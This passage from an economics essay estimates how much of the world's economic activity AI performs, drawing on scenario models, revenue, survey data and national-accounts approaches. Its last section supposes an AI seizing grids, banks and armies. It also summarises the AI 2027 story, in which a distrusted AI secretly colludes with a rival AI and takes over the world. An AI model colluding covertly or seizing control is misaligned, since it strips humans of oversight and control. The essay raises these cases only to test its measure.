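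Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in this model can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. According to a note, "automated" refers to what AI is capable of doing, so these are potential shares. The standard settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. In a version with less productive research, uncertain investors and workers who can never change tasks, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

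None of those three changes slows the adoption of AI that already works. Epoch AI calls GATE's results conditional forecasts and does not endorse them as predictions. They are most useful as a rough upper limit on speed, showing how quickly the AI share might follow the potential share if little except the supply of computation constrained it.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios: adoption as a separate number

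Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, treat adoption separately. For the United States, they multiply the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the fraction of that work in which people actually use it:

work done with AI = affected tasks × adoption

They estimate 14% and 10% for mid-2026, so AI plays a part in about 1.4% of the work. They then assume three values of each for the start of 2030.

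Work done with AI includes work in which AI only helps a person. The scenarios also assume that AI does 50%, 75% or 90% of this work outright. Multiplying the share of work done with AI by that fraction approximates the AI share under the counting rule described earlier, which excludes assistance. Leaving adoption out of the calculation gives the corresponding potential share.

| Start of 2030 | Affected tasks | Adoption | Work done with AI | AI share | Potential share | GDP growth | Unemployment |
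|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 4% | 2% | 10% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 12% | 9% | 22.5% | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 30% | 27% | 45% | 15.4% | 11.9% |

The default clock starts before 2030 only in the extreme scenario. On that scenario's assumed growth curves, the AI share passes 10% around the middle of 2028. GDP in 2030 is 32% higher in that scenario than it would be without AI, compared with 8% in the substantial scenario and under 2% in the modest one.

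Adoption matters more than capability in all three scenarios. In the extreme scenario, affected tasks grow 3.6-fold from mid-2026, while adoption grows sixfold. Limited adoption also helps explain why economic growth is so much lower than in GATE. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks, but people use it for only 40% of that work, whereas GATE's planner uses it wherever doing so is economically worthwhile.

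The scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. But they asked 10,980 American adults what they expect. The median answers were that AI will be able to do six of eight listed tasks by 2030, that people will use it for 40% of the work it can do, and that it will do about half of that work alone. Using those answers as inputs, the model gives results close to the substantial scenario.

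In the model, AI never affects physical work, so affected tasks cannot exceed 62.4% of the total, the share of employment in cognitive occupations. Even if people used AI for all of that work and AI did 90% of it outright, the AI share would stop at 56%. The model therefore can't show how long the AI share would take to rise from 10% to 90%, and the scenarios end in 2030 largely because they leave out robots. AI's progress is also fixed in advance by assumption, so AI that speeds up research doesn't make AI able to do more tasks any sooner. The scenarios therefore don't test the feedback that shortens Davidson's estimate from 12 years to five.

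### A fast technology that spreads slowly

Suppose AI's abilities improve quickly but companies, courts and customers adapt slowly:

| Year | Potential share | Adoption | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2033 | 90% | 8% | 7% |
| 2034 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 2039 | 100% | 35% | 35% |
| 2044 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 2049 | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The potential share takes three years to rise from 10% to 90%, while the AI share takes 15. In 2033 AI could already do 90% of all work, but an official who looked only at the AI share would think the transition had not begun. An office worker in that year might reasonably plan for a long career. Someone responsible for making AI safe before it could do almost everything had only three years, which had passed by 2033.

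Mixing the two shares gives meaningless results. A transition measured from when AI does 10% of the work to when it could do 90% would start in 2034 and end in 2033.

### A ban that ends

People may also hold AI back on purpose. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short forum post, considers the view that governments will keep AI out of fields such as housing and medicine. Very capable AI could then exist without making everyone rich, and economic growth would not reveal it.

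Suppose the potential share rises from 10% in 2030 to 90% in 2042, but governments limit AI to 5% of all work. While the limit is in place, developers build large datacentres for research, and companies test AI in small trials. The limit ends in 2045, and the AI share passes 10% that year and 90% in 2048. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 12 years for the potential share and three years for the AI share.

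The two durations are connected through the lag between the shares:

AI share's duration = potential share's duration + lag at 90% − lag at 10%

Impact is faster than capability whenever the lag between them shrinks. After the ban, the lag shrinks from 15 years at 10% to six years at 90%, so the AI share's duration is 12 + 6 − 15 = 3 years. In the example of slow adoption, the lag grows from four years to 16, so the duration is 3 + 16 − 4 = 15 years.

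How suddenly AI takes over work when a ban ends depends on whether developers keep building datacentres during the ban. If they stop, there are too few copies of AI to do the work, and the potential share stays low as well. If they continue, the gap between the potential and actual shares shows how much work AI could take over soon after governments lift the ban. In this example, the gap is 85 percentage points in 2042. A government that wants a gradual transition would do better to lift such a ban one industry at a time.

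### When to use each share

The AI share is better for questions about jobs, wages, taxes and training, because people lose work only when someone gives it to AI. The potential share is better for judging how long people have to make AI safe, defend against its misuse or agree on rules before it can do most things. It is also the only one that gives warning of a sudden change after a ban. Baumann's suggestion to switch to the potential share when AI is capable but undeployed therefore goes too far. In that situation observers need both, because the gap between them matters most.

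The AI share is easier to observe than the potential share, because AI's work shows up in invoices, computer logs and company surveys. The potential share depends on what would happen if organisations changed how they work, and most have not tried. Davidson acknowledges that the percentage of tasks AI can perform will be hard to measure, that the economy has no fixed list of tasks, and that the percentage depends on cost. If reviewing a contract costs $500 with AI and a lawyer charges $200, the task does not count as one AI can perform. If the price of computation then falls by 80%, the task does count, even though the AI's abilities have not changed.

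Testing AI on separate tasks can also be misleading. Davidson points out that automating a fifth of a job is difficult because its tasks depend on each other and one person knows the whole context. Reorganising the work usually takes decades. AI may therefore pass a test on every task in an office without meeting the condition that the office could adapt within a year.

In interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. If that happens, outsiders who test only public models will underestimate AI's potential share of economic activity.

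AI's ability is hard to measure separately from its use, as an estimate of affected tasks by Korinek and colleagues shows. Their figure for mid-2026, which they call conservative, is 14%. It is based on tasks for which people already use Anthropic's Claude models at work, with assistance given half weight. A ban on using AI at work would push this figure towards zero even if the models kept improving.

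Observers can estimate the potential share from the organisations that already use AI the most. If the leading insurers let AI settle 60% of their claims and the average insurer lets it settle 10%, then 10% is the figure for the AI share and 60% is a reasonable lower estimate for the potential share, provided that there are enough chips for the rest of the industry to follow. This method works only where some organisations are free to use AI for the work. Where the law bars AI everywhere, observers have to rely on trials and expert judgement, and should publish a range instead of a single figure.

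## Estimating the AI share from today's data

No statistical office publishes the AI share, but in 2026 companies, survey researchers and economists published figures for related quantities, such as how much customers pay for AI and how much working time it saves. Each of these quantities differs from the AI share in identifiable ways. Together, the figures suggest that AI performs between 0.1% and 2% of the world's economic activity.

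### What customers pay

Anthropic, which makes Claude, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had revenue of about $10 billion that quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that pace, their combined revenue would be about $108 billion a year.

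Turning this revenue into a share requires the size of the world economy. Second Thoughts' *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* (2026) equates revenue of $47 billion a year with 0.037% of the global economy, which implies a gross world product of about $127 trillion. The two companies' revenue is then about 0.085% of world output. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole market for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) is approaching $200 billion a year. That is about 0.16% of world output.

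Adding up the revenue of every company in the supply chain would give a figure that is much too large. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). If it bought all of that from cloud companies, at most $7 billion of its $17 billion in revenue was its own value added. Adding the cloud companies' $10 billion in sales to Anthropic's revenue would count the same computing twice.

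Including chip sales would distort the total even more. DeLong (2026), in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, reports that customers spent $30 billion on generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, while chip designers sold almost $100 billion of AI chips. The chips are an investment in future computing. Their price also pays for the work of designing and making them, most of which AI did not do.

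The two largest developers also record revenue differently. When customers buy AI through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only the part that the platform passes on. If a customer pays $100 and the platform passes on $80, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI would record $80.

Annualizing a quarter's revenue overstates the year's total when revenue is growing quickly. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue implies about $68 billion a year, but its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was only $33.24 billion. The AI share also depends on which economy the revenue is compared with. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* (2026) puts generative AI revenue at 0.42% of US GDP. But the customers are all over the world, and US GDP is about a quarter of gross world product, so the revenue is about 0.1% of gross world product.

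Even a perfect revenue figure would probably understate AI's share of economic activity. In the earlier lawyer example, the AI received 5% of the client's payment but did 30% of the work by the Shapley value. Revenue also leaves out free chatbots and the AI that companies run for their own use. Other errors push the estimate up. Revenue includes payments for AI that merely assists people, which the counting rule excludes. DeLong also wonders whether customers find today's AI useful or are spending now to prepare for later models. If they are mostly preparing, revenue exaggerates how much useful work AI does.

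### AI as an island

The closest existing measure to the AI share comes from Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*. They imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories sit on an island, which imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services. "AI GDP" is what the island produces minus what it imports. For the United States in 2025, in billions of dollars:

AI GDP = 109.6 (training) + 164.4 (AI services) − 11.9 (electricity) − 11.4 (labour) = 250.7

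That is about 0.8% of US GDP, which was roughly $30 trillion. Korinek and McKelvey compare it to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

The estimate starts with the electricity consumption of data centres, which is used to work out how many hours AI chips ran. Those hours are then multiplied by the hourly cost of renting the chips. The estimate assumes that half of the computing goes into research and training and half into serving users, and that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing. Both assumptions are rough, because AI companies publish little about either.

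The $164.4 billion for AI services is much more than customers paid. Worldwide spending was only $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, even after a year of rapid growth. One reason for the difference is that the method includes free chatbots and AI that companies run for themselves, which revenue figures miss. It values all of these at the cost of computing plus the markup, so a data centre running a useless program all day adds as much to AI GDP as one running a useful program.

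Training is a second reason to think 0.8% is too high. Korinek and McKelvey count it as investment by the AI economy, just as national accounts count research as investment. But under the counting rule, work that people direct counts as theirs, and human researchers still direct much of AI training. Excluding training lowers AI GDP to about $141 billion, or just under 0.5% of US GDP.

AI GDP grew by about 145% in 2025 at current prices. After adjusting for quality, Korinek and McKelvey estimate growth of 2,658%, because the price of AI services at a given level of performance falls by about 94% a year. In 2023 dollars, quality-adjusted AI GDP rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $31.2 trillion in 2025, which is about the size of the entire US economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so adding this figure to ordinary GDP would repeat the problem with old prices and wrongly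 suggest that AI already performs half of all economic activity.

Korinek and McKelvey warn that higher scores on AI tests may not translate into economic value. They calculate that the quality improvements could have added at most two percentage points to US real GDP in 2024 and four in 2025, assuming that every improvement in AI passed directly into final goods and services.

### AI in the national accounts

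The new line for AI in the 2025 System of National Accounts will show investment in AI rather than the work that AI does. AI enters US GDP through existing categories such as software, research, semiconductors and data services, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper summarised in *Measuring AI in the U.S. Economy* (New Space Economy, 2026).

Much of AI's contribution to GDP is counted under other industries, because companies buy AI as an input to something else. Suppose a client pays a law firm $200 and the firm pays $10 of that to an AI company. GDP rises by $200, of which statisticians attribute at most $10 to the AI company and $190 to the law firm. If the AI did $60 worth of the work, $50 of that appears as the law firm's value added. If a free chatbot did the same work, it would add nothing to any AI company's sales, and all $60 would appear under legal services.

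Korinek and McKelvey propose a satellite account for AI, a set of tables that statisticians would publish alongside GDP without changing it. This would make the revenue route much more reliable. The account would still record AI's work at the price customers paid, so observers would need surveys or company records to find the missing $50. It may also take a long time to arrive. Korinek and McKelvey note that statisticians took decades to start counting research as investment.

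### Working time

Surveys of workers avoid the problem of prices. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming regularly ask a representative sample of Americans how they use generative AI, and Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* publishes the results. In August 2026, 40.5% of workers used generative AI for work. Workers spent 5.3% of all working hours using it, and it saved them time equal to 2.1% of all working hours, or about 24 minutes per hour of use.

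The 5.3% figure is too high to serve as an AI share because it includes AI users' own work. Someone who spends an hour improving a report with a chatbot has also worked for that hour.

The 2.1% figure comes from asking people how many extra hours they would have needed to get the same work done, as FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) explains. It therefore measures roughly what would be lost without AI. Suppose a company's employees work 1,000 hours and would have needed 1,021 hours without AI. If the AI could do nothing useful alone, its Shapley credit is

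½ × [0 + 1,021 − 1,000] = 10.5 hours' worth of work

or about 1% of the total. The counting rule would give it nothing at all if the employees directed the work and the AI only assisted. Depending on how people divide the credit, the same survey answers support an AI share of 0%, 1% or 2%.

The survey probably also misses some of AI's work. People can only guess how long a task would have taken without AI. More importantly, if a company replaces ten clerks with an AI system, none of them is there to report the time saved. The survey is therefore much better at capturing AI that helps people with their jobs than AI that takes over a whole job.

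This may explain why the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled over the first eight months of 2026 while the time that workers said they saved hardly changed. You and Bye estimate that the revenue rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion. The share of hours saved rose from 1.6% in early 2025 to 2.2% in early 2026 and was 2.1% in August.

Heavier use by existing customers is one likely cause. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. A software company that moves from asking occasional questions to running agents all day will spend far more on AI, even if no more of its employees use it. Another possibility is that much of the extra spending has not yet produced anything useful. The survey and revenue figures are not enough to determine which explanation matters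 more.

Other surveys give different numbers for the same country. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports US Census Bureau data showing that about 55% of workers use AI on the job. A quarter of those users said it saved them less than an hour on a task, and more than 30% said one to two hours. Estimating AI's share of all work from savings per task also requires knowing how often people do each task.

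### Tasks and usage records

Counts of tasks are even more sensitive to definitions. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their tasks they use AI for, and describe its use as "widespread but shallow". According to a St. Louis Fed column of the same title (2026) about the study, at least a fifth of workers use AI on more than 40% of job tasks, counting each task separately, but the share of tasks falls to less than 3% if the threshold is at least half of workers.

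Someone could therefore report that AI has reached 40% of tasks or under 3%, depending on how many users a task needs before it counts. Neither number is an AI share, because neither measures how much of the work AI does. If half of all accountants use AI to check spreadsheets, they may use it for one spreadsheet in ten and do most of the checking themselves.

Records from AI companies can show how people divide work with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, separates "automation", in which the user delegates a whole task, from "augmentation", in which the user and the AI work on it together. The counting rule treats these very differently, and there is some evidence that the difference matters for jobs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) combined the March 2026 edition of the index with payroll records from 25,000 US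 companies. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations where delegation made up a larger share of AI use. The share of collaborative use had no clear relationship with employment.

That is a correlation, and a Danish study that the lab itself cites suggests AI may not be the cause. The study found similar patterns by age, but no link between a company's employment and whether it encouraged its staff to use AI.

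A more basic limitation is that usage records cover only the work people bring to AI. Suppose Claude's users bring it 1,000 tasks and delegate 500 of them, and do another 99,000 tasks without AI. Claude then performs 50% of the tasks in the records but only 0.5% of the users' work. Bick and colleagues add that conversations in chat logs tend to be classified under generic activities that many occupations share. A request to shorten an email, for example, could come from a nurse or a salesperson.

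Korinek, Jones and colleagues accounted for the missing work by combining data on Claude's use with an estimate of adoption. Their figures for mid-2026 imply that AI plays a part in about 1.4% of work in the United States. If people fully delegate half of that work to AI, the lowest proportion in their 2030 scenarios, the AI share is about 0.7%.

Trials of AI agents help estimate AI's potential share, because an agent can complete a project in a trial without any client hiring it. The Remote Labor Index, for example, tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Such projects are a small part of the economy. If agents succeeded at 40% of them, and they made up a tenth of the world's work, the trial would support a potential share of only 4%. Even that would require enough chips for AI to do all of those projects at a price clients would pay.

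### Erdil's threshold for remote work

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated how much revenue AI would earn if it had automated all remote work. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, so these jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, which suggests roughly $30 trillion for the world. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

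The generative AI market has reached about 1% of that $20 trillion threshold. This is about 16% of today's gross world product, so AI's revenue would pass 10% of world output before reaching the threshold.

Erdil used the threshold to forecast a date. If the revenue of Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, kept growing at the same rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000 after inflation. Erdil's median forecast was about 20 years.

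A commenter under the repost objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies put into AI, not what they get out of it. AI developers' revenue is a better choice because their customers are at least paying for AI's output. If the $200 billion market tripled every year, it would reach $20 trillion in a little over four years. This illustrates how much the date depends on which revenue one extrapolates, though Erdil's example of the internet shows that such simple extrapolation is a poor forecast.

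Falling prices are a bigger problem for the threshold, which is accurate only if AI earns about as much as people did for the same work. If AI did all of the world's remote work for a tenth of what people charged, it would earn $2 trillion, and an observer relying on the threshold would think the automation of remote work was only 10% complete.

Erdil's partial answer is that AI may need at least as much computing as the human brains it replaces, in which case it would not be much cheaper than people at first. Erdil also calculated that revenue per AI chip had hardly changed since the launch of ChatGPT, even though the models had become much more capable. But Korinek and McKelvey's 94% yearly fall in prices means a service costing $100 this year costs about $6 next year. They think prices may fall more slowly, or rise, once AI competes directly with human workers, but nobody can yet test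 this for the whole economy.

The threshold is therefore more informative when AI passes it than when AI falls short. Revenue of $20 trillion would show that AI was doing an enormous amount of valuable work, perhaps including some that nobody did before. But if revenue were $2 trillion, AI could have automated a tenth of remote work or all of it.

### The Stanford tracker

Another approach is to look for signs of AI in the economy as a whole. The economist William Nordhaus asked in 2021 whether the world was approaching an "economic singularity", in which information technology makes growth accelerate rapidly, and proposed six tests:

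1. Capital can easily replace labour.
2. Productivity growth is rising.
3. Capital's share of income is rising.
4. The amount of capital per unit of output is rising.
5. Information technology makes up a growing share of capital.
6. More and more productivity growth is missing from official statistics.

Nordhaus concluded at the time that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks the second, third and fifth tests monthly for the United States, along with measures such as output growth, interest rates and electricity generation. It omits the first and sixth because they are hard to measure regularly. It rejects the fourth because machines that can run an economy without people should eventually produce more output per unit of capital, which would lower the capital-output ratio.

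The tracker has 12 indicators. For each one, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, allowing for the tendency of a high or low year to follow another. It then simulates many possible paths for the years after 2019, on the assumption that the indicator stays around its 2010 trend level. Finally, it checks where the latest one-year average falls among the simulated values:

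| Position among the simulated values | Classification |
|---|---|
| Top 5% | Strong evidence |
| Next 15% | Mild evidence |
| Middle 60% | Neutral |
| Bottom 20% | Contradictory evidence |

In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Takeoff Tracker listed strong evidence in two indicators, mild evidence in three and neutral evidence in seven. The lab found no decisive evidence of takeoff. It has since renamed the tracker the Transformation Tracker, and on 1 July it changed its rating for real interest rates from neutral to mild. The tracker now lists two indicators as strong, four as mild and six as neutral, and the lab's overall verdict is unchanged.

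The two strong results, for capital's share of income and the share of software and research in companies' fixed assets, do not show that AI caused a shift towards capital. Both shares have been rising since long before ChatGPT. Because the simulations assume that each indicator stays near its 2010 level, the continuation of an old trend can count as strong evidence. The lab chose this assumption deliberately because it wants to detect a lasting shift towards capital.

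Some of the mild results could also be due to chance. If nothing has changed since 2010, each indicator has a 20% probability of landing in the top two categories, so two or three of the 12 would typically land there. Six did, although the indicators are related and several share the same trends.

The measures closest to actual output, which are output growth, labour productivity and total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain), have not moved. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve, similarly finds that AI has had only small effects on productivity so far, and that the recent improvement in US productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

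This is good evidence against explosive growth today, but much weaker evidence about the AI share. Suppose AI takes over 10% of the economy's work during the next ten years and does it 30% more cheaply. Total costs would fall by 3%, or about 0.3% a year. Ordinary fluctuations in growth could easily hide an effect that small, even though the AI share would have reached 10%.

### A range for late 2026

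The estimates differ by a factor of more than 60, mostly because they measure different things:

| Measure | Result | Why it may be too high | Why it may be too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | 0.085% of world output | Includes AI that only assists | Leaves out other developers and free use |
| All generative AI revenue, August 2026 | 0.16% of world output | Includes AI that only assists | AI's work may be worth more than its price |
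| AI GDP, 2025 | 0.8% of US GDP | Includes training and wasted computing | AI's work may be worth more than its price |
| Delegated tasks, mid-2026 | 0.7% of US work | Assumes that people delegate half | Relies on a conservative estimate of affected tasks |
| Working time saved, August 2026 | 2.1% of US hours | Gives AI all the credit for joint work | Misses AI that replaced whole jobs |
| Working time spent with AI, August 2026 | 5.3% of US hours | Counts people's own work | Misses AI that works alone |

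All six leave out most older kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose advertisements or recommend films, even though these qualify under the counting rule. If these systems did $1 trillion worth of work a year, they would add about 0.8 percentage points to AI's share of world economic activity.

A defensible range for AI's share of the world economy is 0.1% to 2%. The low end is close to what customers pay for generative AI. The high end allows for older AI systems and for AI contributing much more than its price reflects. US AI GDP would also reach roughly that level in 2026 if it grew as fast as in 2025. The true figure is more likely below 1% than above it, because several of the higher estimates come from the United States and the rest of the world probably uses AI less. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of company surveys in four rich countries shows American firms ahead in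 adoption.

The default clock, which starts at 10%, has therefore not started under any reading that compares AI's actual work with all work in the same year. The figures above 10% measure other things: more than 40% of American workers use AI, but only for a small part of their time, and AI GDP in 2023 dollars is huge because it uses prices that nobody pays any more. Even the figure of 5.3% of working hours, which almost certainly overstates AI's share, is only about half the threshold.

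AI's share may be much higher in particular activities than in the whole economy. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Under the counting rule, AI gets full credit for that work only if the engineers mostly watch or approve it, so AI's share of programming at Anthropic could be lower than 90%. Observers who want early warning should still calculate separate shares for activities such as programming, since these may pass the 10% mark years before the share for the whole economy does.

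Uncertainty about today's share makes little difference to when the clock will start. If AI output triples every year relative to human output, even a twentyfold difference in today's share moves the start by less than three years. A share of 2% would reach 10% in about a year and a half, around the middle of 2028, and a share of 0.1% would get there in a little over four years, in early 2031.

The AI share's growth rate matters more than its current level. The share of working hours that AI saves grew by only about a third between early 2025 and early 2026. If AI output grows that slowly relative to human output, a share of 2% takes about six years to reach 10%, and a share of 0.1% takes about 16. AI revenue has grown much faster than the time people save. Finding out why would help date the start of the transition more than a more precise estimate of today's share would.

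## Applying the measure to a single dominant AI

Baumann wanted the measure to work even if one system came to account for almost all of AI's impact. It works better if that system becomes dominant by selling goods and services, because observers can then use market prices to calculate its share. If the system seizes power instead, there may be no prices to use, and its share may rise only after people have lost control.

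### A system that doubles its output every month

Suppose a single system performs 0.1% of the world's economic activity, the low end of the range for all AI today. It doubles its output every month while everyone else's output stays the same. At starting prices, with total output beginning at $100:

| Month | System's output | Total output | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.10 | $100 | 0.1% |
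| 3 | $0.80 | $100.70 | 0.8% |
| 6 | $6.40 | $106.30 | 6% |
| 6.8 | $11.10 | $111 | 10% |
| 9 | $51.20 | $151.10 | 34% |
| 12 | $409.60 | $509.50 | 80% |
| 13.1 | $899 | $999 | 90% |

The system takes about 6.8 months to grow from 0.1% to 10% of economic activity and another 6.3 months to reach 90%. The transition duration is therefore 6.3 months, but more than half of the time from 0.1% to 90% passes before that period begins. Growth in total output also gives little warning, because after five months the world economy is only about 3% larger, roughly a normal year's growth.

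Yearly figures are too coarse to track a transition this fast. If the system starts at 0.1% on 1 January, its share is 33% for that calendar year and 99.95% for the next. Quarterly figures show more of the transition, with shares of 0.3%, 2.6%, 18%, 63% and 93% in the first five quarters, but they arrive late. If statisticians publish each figure a month after the quarter ends, the first one above 10% comes out in month 10, when the system already performs half of all economic activity. The first figure above 1% comes out just after the true share has passed 10%.

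### A system that seizes control

Suppose a single AI system takes over power grids, banks and armies overnight, while its share of economic activity is still 0.1%. How that share changes depends on what the system does next.

A dominant AI might order people to keep working. As long as they still plan their own work, the counting rule attributes that work to them, and the AI share stays at about 0.1% even though the AI could overrule anyone. Baumann's version of the share, which includes the resources AI controls, would jump to almost 100%. Observers should therefore publish AI's control of resources as a separate figure.

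If a single dominant AI replaces everyone with robots within a month, AI's share of economic activity jumps to nearly 100% and the transition takes a few weeks. That duration is correct, but it doesn't show how long people had to respond, because they lost control before the share rose.

A system that neither buys nor sells may have no measurable share of economic activity. Statisticians usually value what a producer makes for its own use at the market price of similar products, or at cost if there are none. Suppose the system's robots build its power stations, the power stations supply its robot factories, and nobody else makes anything comparable. The cost of a robot depends on the cost of electricity, which depends on the cost of a robot, and neither has a price in dollars. Observers could still compare how much electricity AI and people use, but this would not measure AI's share of economic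 activity.

### *AI 2027* measured by AI share

A detailed scenario provides dated events for testing the measure. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds superhuman AI. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using a system that its safety team distrusts. OpenBrain's AI later makes a secret deal with a rival Chinese AI, and a joint successor replaces them both and takes over the world.

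The dates are probably too early, but only the order and spacing of events matter for testing the measure. OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027, whereas one of the same group's forecasters gave a median of mid 2028 for a similar milestone.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects that the leading developer's revenue will be $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, or about 0.04% and 0.11% of today's gross world product. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* works out how such a company could reach almost $100 billion in annual revenue by mid-2027, and finds that about two-thirds would have to come from AI agents.

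In October 2027 of the scenario, AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Remote jobs account for 46% of US wages, so AI would be doing about 12% of the work that existed in the United States in 2024. If other countries adopt AI as quickly, the worldwide share would be about 7%, based on Erdil's estimate that remote workers earn $20 trillion worldwide.

| Date | Event in the scenario | Rough AI share |
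|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50% | 0.04%, from OpenBrain's revenue |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 automates coding inside OpenBrain | Under 0.1%, from OpenBrain's revenue |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases the weaker Agent-3-mini | 0.08%, from OpenBrain's revenue |
| October 2027 | AI does a quarter of 2024's remote jobs | 7% of original work |
| December 2027 | People probably have their last chance to keep control | Around 10% of original work |
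| Mid-2028 | OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public | Above 10% |
| Late 2029 | Most people do no useful work | Above 90% |

The last three shares are guesses based on the story. By late 2029 a few industries still trade with the robot economy, while everyone else lives on a basic income or pretends to work. Work that people merely approve counts as AI's under the counting rule, so the AI share must be above 90%.

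The transition therefore takes about two years, and almost all of it happens after people have lost control. A government that waited for the AI share to reach 10% would start acting in roughly the last month when it could help.

The most important steps happen inside OpenBrain. In January 2027 the company has a model, Agent-2, that can triple the pace of its algorithmic progress, and decides not to release it. By March it is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, while the best OpenBrain model available to the public is still Agent-3-mini.

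Robots come much later and account for little of the early rise in AI's share. By the end of 2028, factories make a million robots a month. Even at $50,000 each, a year's production would be worth $600 billion, or about 0.5% of today's world output. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the robot economy could double in about a year, partly because it takes a car factory today under a year to turn out cars that together weigh about as much as the factory itself. At one doubling a year, 81-fold growth would take more than six years. AI's share rises faster in the story because AI also takes over work that people were already doing.

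Some of that work is hard to attribute to either humans or AI. In 2028, displaced office workers build factories while Agent-5 tells them what to do at every step through phones and smart glasses. If neither the workers nor Agent-5 could build the factory alone, the Shapley value assigns each side half the credit.

### How research inside the developer enters GDP

AI that a company uses only for its own research contributes to GDP, because national accounts treat research as investment. This research has no sale price, so statisticians generally value it at what it cost plus a mark-up for normal profit.

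Suppose a laboratory spends $40 million on researchers and $60 million on computing. Ignoring the mark-up, its research counts as $100 million of investment, whether or not it discovers anything. AI then replaces the researchers, costs an extra $5 million in computing and produces ten times as many discoveries. Recorded investment falls to $65 million, so the laboratory's research appears to have shrunk even though AI's share of it has risen.

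In Dean's projections, the leading developer's cost of running AI researchers little more than doubles during 2027, while the speed of AI research rises from four times its unassisted pace to 2,000 times. The developer spends $20 billion on computing in the first quarter and uses 6% of it, or $1.2 billion, to run AI researchers. In the last quarter, it uses 6% of $45 billion, or $2.7 billion. At an annual rate, $2.7 billion a quarter is less than 0.01% of gross world product.

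Experiments and the production of training data add a lot to the cost. All internal work takes up 63% of the developer's computing in that quarter, up from 25% in 2024, while the share used to serve customers falls from 33% to 13%. But the internal work would cost only about $28 billion for the quarter, which at an annual rate is 0.09% of world output.

Valuing the work at what people would have charged for it gives an estimate more than a thousand times higher. The 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at about 50 times human speed, so they put in as many hours of thinking as 15 million people. If top researchers earned $1 million a year, that work would be worth $15 trillion, enough to bring the AI share to about 11% in September 2027. But nobody would hire 15 million top researchers at that salary. OpenBrain doesn't have enough computing power to run all the experiments they could think of, so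 the extra researchers are worth much less than the first ones. The true value is somewhere between the two estimates.

### Outgrowing everyone else

An AI system, or the country that owns it, could also become dominant without seizing anything. Suppose one country produces 50% more than another, and both grow by 3% a year. The smaller country is about 14 years behind. Growth may accelerate once AI and robots do most of the work, because a country can then use its output to build more of them. If both countries go through the same acceleration, the smaller one remains 14 years behind. But once the leader's output has doubled every two years for 14 years, it produces 128 times as much as the smaller country.

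Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all the other countries traded with one another, they would form the larger economy and could outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. It also has to stop others from copying its technology. That could mean giving up a lot of money, because its AI companies will want to sell abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are.

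Whether a single company can overtake the rest of the world depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. Suppose a company has $1 trillion of factories and robots, and everyone else has $400 trillion. If its equipment doubles every month, it overtakes everyone else in less than nine months. If it doubles every year, this takes almost nine years, during which competitors will probably develop similar AI.

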